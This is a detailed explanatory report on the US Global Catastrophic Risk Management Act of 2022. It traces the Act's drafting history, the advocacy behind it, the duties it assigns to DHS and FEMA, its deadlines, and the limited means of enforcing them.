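# The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act and its implementation

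## The Act and the emergency system it was added to

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 (the Act) is a United States federal law about disasters large enough to set back or end human civilization. President Joe Biden signed it on 23 December 2022 as sections 7301 to 7309 of the yearly defense authorization, the James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023. The Act assigns duties to the Secretary of Homeland Security (the Secretary), who heads the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and the Administrator of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (the Administrator), who heads FEMA, an agency inside DHS. They must assess the risk of global catastrophe and report on it to Congress, first within a year and then every ten years. They must also write a strategy for keeping Americans fed, sheltered and safe in a catastrophe, test that strategy in an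 exercise, and tell Congress how the exercise went and what further preparation or legal authority the country needs.

### What the terms mean

Most of the Act now sits in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, at sections 821 to 825. Four of the definitions in section 821 settle how far it reaches:

- *Global catastrophic risk* is the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".
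- *Existential risk* is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", which leaves out a future where people survive but civilization never recovers.
- *Global catastrophic and existential threats* are the possible causes. These are threats, likely or unlikely, that could bring about "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization". Congress gave examples: nuclear war, severe global pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, and dangers from emerging technologies, whether anyone intends them or not.
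- A *catastrophic incident* is a natural or man-made disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption to the people, economy or government "in an area". It may have long-lasting national effects or overwhelm state and local resources, but it need not.

An engineered pandemic is an outbreak of a germ that someone has altered to make it spread faster or kill more people. It is a global catastrophic risk because it crosses borders and endangers civilization everywhere, and it is also an existential risk if it could leave no survivors. It counts among the threats both as a pandemic and as a product of emerging technology. A power failure that blacks out a dozen American states for a month, stopping water pumps, leaving hospitals without generator fuel and killing many people, is a catastrophic incident. It is not a global catastrophic risk, because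 civilization continues in other countries.

The definition of threats is a little loose because its clause about critical infrastructure does not require global scale. Read literally, the clause might cover an attack on the American grid alone, but the term being defined and the examples beside it suggest that Congress meant larger threats.

The difference between the world and "an area" matters because Congress used different terms for different duties. The assessment covers global catastrophic and existential risk, while the planning duty, in section 824 of the U.S. Code, covers catastrophic incidents in the United States. That section does not require planners to start from the assessment. They must provide for "basic needs", defined as whatever is necessary for civilians' health, safety and welfare, including food, water, shelter, communications, sanitation, health services and public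 safety.

### Why it is in a defense law

A defense authorization is the annual law in which Congress sets policy for the armed forces and authorizes spending on them (separate appropriations acts provide the money). Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and few members want to vote against it. Most other bills never get a vote of the full House or Senate. A sponsor whose bill has support but no floor time can therefore ask the negotiators of the defense bill to include it, and every year they accept dozens of measures that have little to do with defense. These measures get almost no debate of their own.

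The Act began as a separate Senate bill, S. 4488. ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, a page that tracks the bill, lists its placement on the Senate calendar on 13 December 2022 as the last step. The bill would have expired when that Congress ended three weeks later, but on 23 December a version of it became law as part of the defense act. The original bill directed the President to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk, but the enacted law does not create one.

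### How the United States handles disasters

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2023) explains that American disaster management runs from the bottom up. When a river floods a town, the mayor leads the response. If the town runs short of resources, it turns to charities such as the Red Cross and to neighboring towns with which it has mutual aid agreements. The governor can then declare an emergency and add the state's resources. The governor asks the President for a declaration under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster relief law, only when the flood exceeds the state's capacity. Tribal chief executives can make the same request. FEMA evaluates the request and sends the President a recommendation, and the President decides. Federal aid supplements state and local efforts, and state and local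 officials stay in charge except in extraordinary cases.

The federal government can lead without a governor's request where it has primary jurisdiction, for instance on federal property or after a terrorist attack. The President can also declare some emergencies without a request. President Trump did so for the whole country on 13 March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and all fifty states later received major disaster declarations. The Stafford Act system has therefore already been used in one disaster that struck every state at once, though the state governments kept working throughout.

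FEMA's job in this system is to coordinate. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) likens the agency to a concierge for the federal government's resources, and quotes the emergency managers' saying that responses are "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported". Before FEMA, no single body coordinated federal disaster relief. The nation's governors asked for one in 1977, President Carter drew up the plan, and the agency started work in 1979. It was independent until March 2003, when it became part of the new DHS. In 2023 it assisted with 84 presidentially declared emergencies and major disasters, and across 2022 and 2023 it also deployed eleven times to incidents outside the Stafford Act.

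The Act names two officials because of that history. The Secretary runs the department, while the Administrator holds the civilian emergency management powers. Congress kept that division in section 825, under which nothing in the Act supersedes the Administrator's existing authority, and the Secretary gains no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports.

The system may soon change. President Trump has suggested dissolving FEMA in its current form, and bills before Congress propose changes ranging from making it an independent cabinet-level agency to abolishing it and sending block grants to the states. A House committee passed a large reform bill in 2025, but it had not reached the floor as of July 2026 (Davidson, 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*). On 10 August 2026, Cameron Hamilton became the first permanent Administrator of Trump's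 second term (Frank, 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*). The Act assigns half its duties to the Administrator, a post that had been without a permanent holder for more than eighteen months.

### Operational plans and annexes

Federal officials sort preparedness into five mission areas: prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. A Federal Interagency Operational Plan is a standing plan for how federal agencies work together in one or more of these areas. FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) has a base plan, which describes the general approach to any incident, and seven functional annexes, which cover tasks common to all incidents, such as logistics and communications. It also has five incident annexes, each for one kind of hazard: biological incidents, nuclear and radiological incidents, oil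 and chemical incidents, power outages, and incidents affecting food and agriculture. FEMA issued this edition three months after the Act became law, and none of the five incident annexes is for an asteroid strike or a supervolcano.

FEMA's *Power Outage Incident Annex* (2025) shows what an incident annex does. It covers outages that last longer than 72 hours, affect a large part of the country and leave millions of people without electricity. Utility companies restore the power, and the Department of Energy coordinates any federal help they need, while FEMA coordinates the work of keeping people alive. The annex sets out who talks to whom in the federal response, what information responders will need, and how the loss of power affects water, transport and communications. It is explicitly not a plan for repairing the grid. Its precedents include the 2003 blackout, which cut off power to more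 than 50 million people for up to four days. Hazard annexes of this sort existed before the Act, which came five years after FEMA's *Power Outage Incident Annex* (2017).

The Act requires every Federal Interagency Operational Plan to include a catastrophic incident annex on how to meet civilians' basic needs, whatever the cause of the disaster. Planners must assume that the catastrophe has also hit state and local governments, or left them largely unable to function. The bottom-up system depends on those governments, and a governor whose government has stopped working may be unable to ask the President for help.

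### Who was watching which danger

Before 2022 the federal government had specialists for nearly every danger that the Act gives as an example. NASA searched for asteroids and comets that might hit the Earth. The Department of Health and Human Services prepared for pandemics. The US Geological Survey monitored volcanoes, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration studied the climate. The Departments of Defense, Energy (which looks after the warheads) and State (which negotiates arms control) all dealt with the risk of nuclear war. No agency was as clearly responsible for emerging technologies. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary and the Administrator must coordinate the assessment with officials from all these bodies and from others, such as the Treasury and the Environmental Protection Agency.

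Several earlier federal assessments compared one hazard with another. The broadest was *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), which the Department of Homeland Security led to carry out a presidential directive on national preparedness. Officials from across the government picked 23 kinds of event and estimated how many times a year each would happen and how much harm it would do. They counted deaths, injuries, economic costs, social displacement, psychological distress and environmental damage separately because they saw no sound way to combine them into one score.

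The threshold for getting onto that list was low. A flood qualified if it did more than $100 million in direct damage, and a dam failure if it killed one person. Even the worst cases were modest by the Act's standards. The pandemic was a severe influenza that made a quarter of the population ill, the volcano was in the Pacific Northwest, and the nuclear event was a terrorist bomb in one city. The list omitted war between nuclear powers, asteroids and supervolcanoes. DHS kept most of the results classified, but it acknowledged publicly that where it had relied on historical data, it might not have adequately captured the risk from rare but very destructive events. This is a major limitation for the Act's purposes, because modern history contains no collapse of global civilization from which to calculate how often one might occur.

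DHS also commissioned a series of assessments for its own strategic planning. *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe et al., 2018) sets out the method for the 2018 round. It was written at RAND, the research organization that later wrote the first assessment under the Act. Candidate hazards had to pass screening questions, including whether DHS had a lead or major supporting role in reducing the risk. The 28 that passed included counterfeit goods and human trafficking as well as hurricanes and pandemics. Nuclear attack appeared only as a form of terrorism, and the frequency scale stopped at events that come once in a thousand years. This is a sensible way for a department to decide where to direct its own effort over the next four years, but it tends to leave out dangers that are mainly the responsibility of NASA or the Pentagon, however large they are.

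FEMA's own tools were mostly about readiness. FEMA's *National Risk and Capability Assessment* describes one of them, the National Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment, in which the agency works out how the most catastrophic threats would affect the country and sets targets for the capabilities needed to manage them. States, large cities and tribes do the same exercise for themselves and report how far they are from their targets. The results feed into a yearly report that Congress began requiring in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina. According to FEMA's *2019 National Preparedness Report* (2020), states and territories often placed themselves furthest from their goals in long-term housing, relocating people, and mobilizing and delivering life-sustaining goods. Those are close to the basic needs in the Act, and the states were measuring themselves against disasters far smaller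 than the ones it describes.

By 2022, federal officials had studied pandemics, eruptions and nuclear terrorism as American emergencies, but their assessments did not estimate the chance that any of these would set back the whole world, or their combined risk. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs made the case for doing more in *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the report that accompanied the bill. The committee granted that such events are unlikely and hard to foresee, but thought the government should still be better prepared for them. It cited the National Intelligence Council's view that preparing for improbable disasters may be difficult and expensive, but that planning to soften them can still provide some resilience. The enacted law accordingly calls for expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, and for a list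 of threats that includes "even those that may have very low likelihood".

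## How the bill was written, promoted and changed before it passed

Senator Rob Portman of Ohio, the senior Republican on the Senate's homeland security committee, introduced the bill, S. 4488, on 23 June 2022. His only cosponsor that day was the committee's Democratic chairman, Gary Peters of Michigan. A chairman has a great deal of say over which bills his committee takes up, so Peters's support made a committee vote likely. Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 8574, in the House on 28 July with Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat. Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, cosponsored the Senate bill on 6 August.

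### The case for the bill

The sponsors mainly cited COVID-19 to argue for the bill. Portman said the pandemic had revealed "deadly risks over the horizon for which we are not prepared", in *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, a press release from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs about the committee vote. Peters put more weight on keeping the government working and getting federal help to people in Michigan and elsewhere, in the committee's *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*.

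Both press releases mention new diseases, biotechnology accidents, supervolcanoes, solar flares and artificial intelligence. Solar flares are not in any version of the bill. The releases leave out nuclear war, asteroids and climate change, which every version includes as examples. They also call the bill the "Mitigation Act", which was never its title.

Two former members of Congress made the fullest public argument for the bill in an August op-ed, *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security*. Brad Carson had been Under Secretary of the Army, and Mike Rogers had chaired the House Intelligence Committee. They granted that federal agencies already dealt with pandemics, asteroids and arms control, but complained that each agency had its own priorities, resources and sense of urgency, and that nobody had ever assessed the dangers or planned for them together. The complaint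 was largely fair, since even the broad federal assessment of 2011 had left out several of the largest dangers. Carson and Rogers most valued the bill's risk assessment and its review of continuity planning, the arrangements that keep the federal government's essential functions running through an attack or disaster. They called those arrangements the country's "last line of defense".

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy group, argued for the bill on grounds of cost. FAS's *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* put American losses from COVID-19 at more than $16 trillion, compared with a White House estimate of $65 billion to help prevent the next pandemic. That is a good argument for spending on pandemic prevention but a weaker one for this bill, which would have produced reports, a strategy and an exercise but paid for no vaccines or laboratories. FAS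 also wanted the government to keep updating and testing its plans afterwards, so it seems to have seen the bill as a first step.

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs gave its own reasons for the bill in the accompanying report, in a two-paragraph background section that cites two publications. The first, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021*, is by the Global Challenges Foundation, which works on the international management of such risks. The committee drew on it for a list of present dangers (weapons of mass destruction, catastrophic climate change and ecological collapse) and a warning about the abuse of new technology. The second, *Global Trends 2040*, is a 2021 forecast by the National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies. Carson and Rogers quoted the same forecast at length, including its examples of man-made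 threats: runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war.

These sources support the claim that serious institutions were worried. The Senate report does not estimate how likely any of the dangers are, and it offers no evidence that an interagency committee would reduce them or help the country cope.

### What part advocacy groups played

At least one group concerned with these risks lobbied on the bill. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk* lists S. 4488 and H.R. 8574 as the two bills in the group's disclosures, and names four lobbyists. Andy Keiser had been chief of staff to Rogers, the co-author of the op-ed. Natalie Enclade had directed FEMA's work on individual and community preparedness and had worked on loan to the Senate homeland security committee. Ryan Berger had been a senior aide to Senator Joni Ernst. ProPublica does not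 give dates or payments for the work, or say what the lobbyists asked for. Keiser's old job connects the lobbying to the op-ed but does not prove that the group arranged the op-ed.

The group probably had close ties to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. According to *Jared Brown*, a biography from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Brown was the institute's director of US and international policy and also president of the "Action Fund on Emerging Technology and Risk". That fund is very likely the same group, although the words in its name are in a different order.

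Brown was well placed to advise on such a bill. He had been an analyst of emergency management at the Congressional Research Service, then became special advisor for government affairs at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research group. When GCRI announced the appointment, it said he was now applying his knowledge of government to global catastrophic risk. No document shows that he or his colleagues suggested any of the bill's language, though they may have, since it uses the field's vocabulary.

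The Future of Life Institute's lobbying record is weak evidence to the contrary. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* covers one engagement with outside lobbyists. It lists eight bills, mostly about federal spending and technological competition, but not S. 4488. The institute could have worked on the bill through its own staff or through Brown's other organization.

Funders of advocacy around the Act are easier to trace after it passed than before. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* describes how the organization, which directs its members' charitable giving, helped launch the advocacy group Global Shield with a $550,000 grant. In September 2024 Global Shield brought together members of Congress and people from FEMA and RAND to discuss how to carry out the Act. Nothing comparable has come to light for 2022. When Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group that works on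 these risks in Spanish-speaking countries, posted a summary of the new law online, a reader asked what had mattered most in getting it enacted, but nobody in the discussion answered.

People from the existential-risk field promoted the bill, and at least one of their organizations lobbied on it, but it is not known who first proposed it or who drafted it.

### Four versions of the text

Portman's original text went to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in June. On 3 August the committee approved a substitute (an amendment that replaces the whole text) offered by Portman and Senator Alex Padilla of California. Ten senators were present for the voice vote, which left no record of who was for or against.

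The third version is amendment SA 6464 to the Senate's defense bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2022) for 11 October. The fourth is the law itself, most of which is now in the U.S. Code.

| Provision | Introduced, 23 June | Substitute, 3 August | SA 6464, 11 October | Law, 23 December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interagency committee | Within 90 days | Within 90 days, with more members | None; the Secretary consults listed officials | None; the Secretary and the Administrator coordinate with listed officials |
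| President's role | Sets up the committee; delivers the assessment, strategy and recommendations | Same | None; most duties go to the Secretary | None; duties go to the Secretary and the Administrator |
| Continuity report | Within 180 days of the assessment | Same deadline, longer contents | None | None |
| Deadline for the civilian strategy | One year after enactment | None | None | None |
| Implementation plan | Within 90 days of the strategy | None | None | None |
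| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Openness | Assessment unclassified and strategy public, with restricted annexes allowed | Same | No rule | No rule |
| Director of National Intelligence | On the committee | On the committee | Not listed | Not listed |
| Chair of the Federal Reserve | On the committee | On the committee | Listed for consultation | Not listed |
| Forecast of whether risk will rise or fall | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | 10 years |
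| "Destroy" in the definition of global catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside experts | Experts on catastrophic and existential risk, including from outside government | Same | Same | Experts on six kinds of hazard; no mention of where they work |
| Repeat assessments | None | Every 10 years | Every 10 years | Every 10 years |

### August: the strategy loses its deadline

The original bill set deadlines for civilian protection. If President Biden had signed it on 23 December 2022, the strategy for feeding and sheltering Americans would have been due a year later, a plan for carrying it out by March 2024, a national exercise by March 2025 and a report to Congress by March 2026. The implementation plan had to cover how the government would prepare the organizations involved, teach the public its role, and stop foreign adversaries from undermining the effort.

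The August substitute turned the strategy into an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan and set no date for it. The exercise was still due within a year, but that year now began when officials added the annex. The report to Congress was due a year after the exercise. If officials never added the annex, neither the exercise nor the report would ever be due. The substitute also removed the implementation plan and a requirement that state, local and tribal governments and the owners of critical infrastructure take part in the exercise.

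The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs did not explain either cut. In its report, it said only that the substitute incorporated technical drafting help from federal agencies, clarified definitions, enlarged the interagency committee, changed the reporting and exercise requirements, and added a rule protecting the Administrator's existing authority. Plausibly, the agencies preferred to add to plans they already maintained, and an annex to an existing plan seemed not to need its own implementation plan. The report's opening summary still describes the implementation plan as part of the bill, evidently an oversight.

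Other changes in August strengthened the bill. They replaced a single assessment with one every ten years and added sanitation and health services to "basic needs". The committee's new members included the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the Army Corps of Engineers.

The substitute also broadened the definition of a catastrophic incident. In June the term covered only events that damaged or interrupted several levels of critical infrastructure badly enough to threaten Americans' health or safety. From August onward, extraordinary casualties alone were enough. The new definition clearly covers a pandemic that kills a great many people while power and water systems keep running, which the June definition might have excluded.

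### October: the committee and the President disappear

The Senate Committee on Armed Services' defense bill, the *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023*, originally had four divisions, covering the Defense Department, military construction, the Energy Department's national security work, and funding tables. Senator Jack Reed filed SA 6464 on behalf of Peters and Portman to add a fifth division for homeland security and government affairs. The global catastrophic risk provisions came first in that division, followed by fourteen other subtitles on subjects such as satellite cybersecurity, the safety of houses of worship, and electric vehicles for federal fleets.

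This version dropped the interagency committee, which had been the bill's central feature, although the bill's official purpose was still "to establish an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk". Under the earlier texts, a senior representative of the President and FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience would have co-chaired the committee. The October text instead listed its proposed members as officials for the Secretary to consult.

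The change removed a set of meetings and also made it harder to require other departments to help. A President can order the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Energy to contribute staff and information, but the Secretary of Homeland Security can only ask, because all three secretaries are cabinet members of equal rank. The members of a consultation list also have no chair and no duty to keep working between assessments.

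Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, ran a question about the committee, the bill's best-known feature. It resolved the question "No", even though a law called the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act passed.

The continuity report was dropped at the same time. It would have assessed whether the government's plans could keep essential functions going after a global catastrophe, and whether the President should revise the executive order and the directive behind those plans. It would also have proposed a budget. The August substitute had expanded the report to cover gaps in technology and include a plan to involve senior leaders more in continuity exercises.

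Peters and Portman had both cited this review when promoting the bill, and Carson and Rogers had called it critical. Two months after strengthening it, the sponsors left the review out of their own amendment. The Congressional Record prints the amendment without explanation. The sponsors may have dropped the review because the duties had moved from the President to the Secretary, while continuity planning is presidential policy and covers the whole executive branch, but this is a guess. Founders Pledge reports that Global Shield later worked with Congress to require a new review of continuity plans.

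SA 6464 also left out the earlier texts' requirements that Congress receive an unclassified assessment and that the strategy be public, with secret details confined to annexes. The law neither requires nor forbids publishing either document.

### The final negotiations

The Senate ordered SA 6464 to lie on the table, which meant it could take up the amendment later. The amendment was written for one defense bill, H.R. 7900, but the law came from another, H.R. 7776, as recorded in U.S. Congress' *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022). The last changes therefore came between October and December, while members of the two chambers settled the final text. No published reason for them has surfaced.

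Some of the cuts concern intelligence or banking, which have their own committees in Congress. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, had already been dropped from the list in October. The final text also dropped the review of intelligence collection and early warning, removed the chair of the Federal Reserve (the central bank), and no longer included the financial sector among the parts of the economy that planners should assume may be damaged. Committees often object when a defense bill strays into their subjects, and such objections would account for all of these cuts. The same process might explain why the FEMA Administrator became a joint leader of the assessment and why the House committee that handles FEMA legislation became one of the four committees that receive the report. This is an inference from the text, and other explanations are possible.

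The loss of the intelligence review is probably the most serious of these late cuts. Congress would have learned from the review how well existing systems could detect threats such as an unusual outbreak or an approaching asteroid. The Secretary must still explain what limits the government's ability to assess the risks, which might reveal some of the same weaknesses, but the law no longer requires a direct assessment of whether the warning systems work. The intelligence agencies and the Federal Reserve can take part, since the Secretary and the Administrator may add anyone they consider appropriate, but the law's omission of the Director of National Intelligence is odd because the Senate report based part of its case on an intelligence forecast.

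The cut from 30 years to 10 applies only to the forecast of whether the risk is likely to rise or fall significantly, and why. Experts must still estimate the total risk over the next 30 years. Ten years matches the interval between assessments, so the negotiators may have wanted each forecast to last until the next one. The drawback is that a danger that grows over several decades, such as climate change, may grow little in the first ten years.

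Removing "destroy" probably changed the tone more than the scope, because an event that destroyed civilization would also "significantly harm" it, and the law keeps existential risk as a separate term for human extinction. The negotiators also rewrote the definition of threats, replacing the earlier versions' references to harm "at the global scale" or human extinction with wording that includes the failure or destruction of critical infrastructure. The two edits move the language slightly away from the end of civilization and toward the kind of emergency that DHS and FEMA already handled.

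The new wording on experts may matter more. Every earlier version required regular consultation with experts on global catastrophic and existential risks, including some from universities, companies and nonprofits. The law instead asks for experts on the six kinds of hazard it lists as examples of threats. Federal employees alone could meet that requirement for most of these hazards. The law also no longer specifically calls for people who study catastrophic risk as a whole and might ask, for example, how a nuclear war could make it harder to contain a pandemic.

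On 13 December, ten days before the defense act became law, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs published a report that still recommended the August text, including the interagency committee and the continuity review. The Senate committee's chairman and senior Republican had both given up those provisions in October. Anyone who looks up S. 4488 finds the August version as its final text, which helps explain why so many later accounts describe an interagency committee that does not exist.

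### The cost estimate

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, covered S. 4488 in one line of a table dated 9 November 2022. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs reprinted that line in its report. CBO expected the bill to have no effect on direct spending, which doesn't require a yearly vote, and to change revenue by between zero and $500,000 over ten years. It also found that the bill would impose no mandates on state and local governments or private companies.

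CBO listed direct spending as zero but marked spending that depends on yearly appropriations "Not estimated". That second category would have included nearly all the cost of the work: staff time, research contracts, writing the strategy and a national exercise. CBO was also reviewing the August version, with its interagency committee and continuity report, so even a full estimate would not have matched the law that President Biden signed six weeks later.

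None of the four versions authorized money for the work. The June and August texts would have required the President to propose a budget for continuity programs, but that requirement was dropped along with the continuity report.

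## What the law requires, of whom and by when

Sections 7303 to 7308 of the Act impose six duties. The table lists them in the order of the U.S. Code. The Code's editors placed sections 7306 to 7308 in notes under section 824, but these notes are as binding as the other sections.

| Section | Duty | Responsible official | Partners | Recipient | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7303 | Coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk | The Secretary and the Administrator | Senior officials from across the government | None; it feeds the section 7304 report | None of its own |
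| 7304 | Report the assessment | The Secretary | The Administrator; experts on six kinds of hazard | Four congressional committees | 23 December 2023, then every ten years |
| 7305 | Add a catastrophic incident annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan | The Secretary | The Administrator and the section 7303 partners | None | None |
| 7306 | Test the strategy in an exercise | The Administrator | None specified | None | One year after the annex |
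| 7307 | Recommend preparations and new legal powers | The Secretary | The Administrator and the section 7303 partners | Congress | None |
| 7308 | Report on the strategy and the exercise | The Secretary | The Administrator | Congress | One year after the exercise |

### The partners

For the assessment, the Secretary and the Administrator must work with senior representatives of:

- the President's national security adviser and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy;
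- the Departments of State, Justice, Energy, Health and Human Services, Commerce, the Interior, the Treasury, Defense and Transportation;
- the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA, the National Science Foundation, the US Agency for International Development and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff;
- anyone else the Secretary and the Administrator consider appropriate.

The law also names particular officials in most of the departments, such as the director of the FBI, the Department of Energy's under secretary for nuclear security, and the head of the Army Corps of Engineers.

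The Department of Agriculture is not on the list, which is odd because the listed partners must help with the annexes, and the annexes must provide for food. The Secretary and the Administrator can add the department, but they can only ask for its help.

### The dates

The assessment report was due by 23 December 2023. It goes to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, and the Armed Services Committees of both chambers. The law does not require sending it to the House Committee on Homeland Security, which also oversees DHS. The report must cover nine subjects. The Secretary must also share the consulted experts' input with the federal partners.

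DHS published the first assessment around the end of October 2024, according to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). That was about ten months after the deadline, although the committees may have received it on a different date. The next report is due by 23 December 2033. The law's ten-year period most naturally runs from the original deadline, so the late first report does not postpone the second.

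The annexes have no deadline, because the Senate committee removed it in August 2022. The exercise and the final report do have deadlines, but each runs from the step before it. Suppose the Secretary adds the annex on 1 March 2027:

- The Administrator must lead the exercise by 1 March 2028.
- If the Administrator holds it early, on 15 October 2027, the final report is due by 15 October 2028, because the year runs from the exercise itself.
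- If the exercise slips to 1 September 2028, it is six months late. The final report is then not due until 1 September 2029, and a report sent that day would be on time.

If DHS never adds an annex, the deadlines that depend on it never start to run. DHS would still be neglecting a duty, since under the law the Secretary "shall" supplement the plans, but it would not have missed a deadline.

It is also unclear when the one-year period for the exercise begins. Section 7305 requires an annex to each plan, but section 7306 counts from the addition of "the annex", as if there were only one. If officials added an annex to the response and recovery plan in 2027 and to the last of the other plans in 2029, they could argue that the exercise was not due until 2030. Counting from the first annex seems closer to the law's purpose of finding out whether the strategy works.

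The recommendations to Congress have no deadline either. The Secretary may put them in the final report but does not have to wait for it. Some of them depend on there being a strategy to carry out, but the Secretary could tell Congress about a known gap in preparedness or a missing legal power at any time.

Only the assessment report recurs. The Act requires one exercise and one final report, and it sets no schedule for revising the annexes.

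### Limits on authority

Section 7309, which is section 825 of the U.S. Code, limits the Secretary's new authority to coordinating and facilitating the assessments and reports. That authority doesn't cover the annexes or the exercise, so the Secretary and the Administrator must rely on powers they already had for those. Those powers are probably enough, since FEMA had already written and rehearsed plans for other disasters.

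The Secretary's powers under the Act may not be enough to carry out the plan. Suppose the planners conclude that feeding people through a long national blackout would require grocery distributors to share data on their stocks and the Department of Energy to store spare transformers. The Act does not let the Secretary order the distributors or the Department to do so. The Secretary would have to find the power in another law, persuade them, or ask Congress for it. Section 7307 provides for asking Congress by requiring recommendations on "additional authorities".

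A Secretary could not cite the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as grounds for taking over disaster response, because it protects the Administrator's powers under the Stafford Act and the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act.

The Act appropriates no money, so DHS and FEMA have to pay for all six duties out of whatever else Congress gives them.

### When an agency misses a reporting duty

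Reporting requirements in a statute are legally binding, unlike those that appear only in a committee report, as the Congressional Research Service's *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?* explains. Congress can also encourage timely reporting by allowing an agency to transfer funds or waive sanctions only once it has submitted a report, as the Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) notes. The Act contains no such provision, so DHS loses nothing automatically by missing a deadline.

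That leaves Congress to press for the report. Committee members can write to the Secretary, hold hearings and subpoena officials. They can also request a review from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The closest precedent is the Quadrennial Homeland Security Review, a review of national strategy that DHS must carry out every four years. According to GAO's *Quadrennial Homeland Security Review* (2025), DHS has missed every deadline for the resulting report:

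| Due | Issued |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2009 | February 2010 |
| 31 December 2013 | June 2014 |
| 31 December 2017 | Never; DHS prepared a draft in 2018 |
| 31 December 2021 | April 2023 |

GAO also found that DHS had not fully met 10 of the 21 legal requirements for the 2023 review. Officials could not say why, because the people who did the work had kept few records and had since left the office. Skipping a report had also made the next one harder, since staff had to reconstruct how threats had changed over nine years. The assessment under the Act is even more exposed to this loss of knowledge, because few of the officials who worked on the first one are likely to be in the same jobs in 2033.

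GAO can use an audit like this to explain a failure and embarrass the department, but it can only recommend changes. DHS had carried out two of the seven recommendations from GAO's earlier audits of the review, though it agreed with the two new ones. Audits are also slow, and GAO published this one more than three years after the deadline DHS missed.

Congress has more leverage through spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* notes that appropriations acts sometimes change the law as well as provide money. Congress could use one to set a deadline for the annexes or to withhold funds until they exist. It would be hard to find funds that members are willing to withhold, though, because few would want to cut disaster relief to get a report. *The Wall's Missing Pieces*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, recalls that the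 group joined 50 other organizations in asking Congress to refuse DHS more border funding until it produced an overdue report. The group did not suggest withholding the department's funding over the missing quadrennial review.

A lawsuit claiming that the first assessment left out required material would probably fail, because courts generally will not judge whether a report to Congress is good enough. In *Guerrero v. Clinton* (1998), the Ninth Circuit treated such a report as a tool for Congress's own use, with no legal consequences for anyone else. The court applied that rule again in *American Small Business League v. Maria Contreras-Sweet* (2018).

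A court can, however, rule against the government for failing to produce a required report at all, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan* (2007). The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires a research plan every three years and a scientific assessment at least every four years. By August 2007 the plan was a year late and the assessment more than two and a half years late. Three environmental groups sued, and the judge ruled for them on both documents.

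To sue, the groups had to show standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court can remedy. They had standing because the 1990 law gave the public a right to comment on the research plan, and officials had denied them that right by not writing one. The judge applied the same argument to the assessment, reasoning that comments on the plan would have influenced the research that the assessment had to evaluate.

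That argument is hard to apply to the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which does not give the public a right to comment on the assessment or the annexes, or even to see them. An expert might claim a right to be heard under the consultation requirement, but the Secretary chooses which experts to consult. In 2019 a federal court in Washington dismissed a similar case, *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of State*, summarized in the Climate Litigation Database. The State Department had failed to submit two climate reports on time, but the court found that the plaintiff had no standing because the treaty under which they were due did not require their disclosure.

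A suit over the annexes would also have to identify a specific and mandatory duty, because courts order an agency to act only where the law imposes one. In *CBD v. DOI*, an environmental group had standing to demand updated studies of abandoned oil and gas structures in the Gulf, but it lost because it could not identify such a duty. Section 7305 is probably specific enough, since it requires a particular document in particular plans. But the annexes have no deadline, so the plaintiff would have to prove that DHS had delayed unreasonably.

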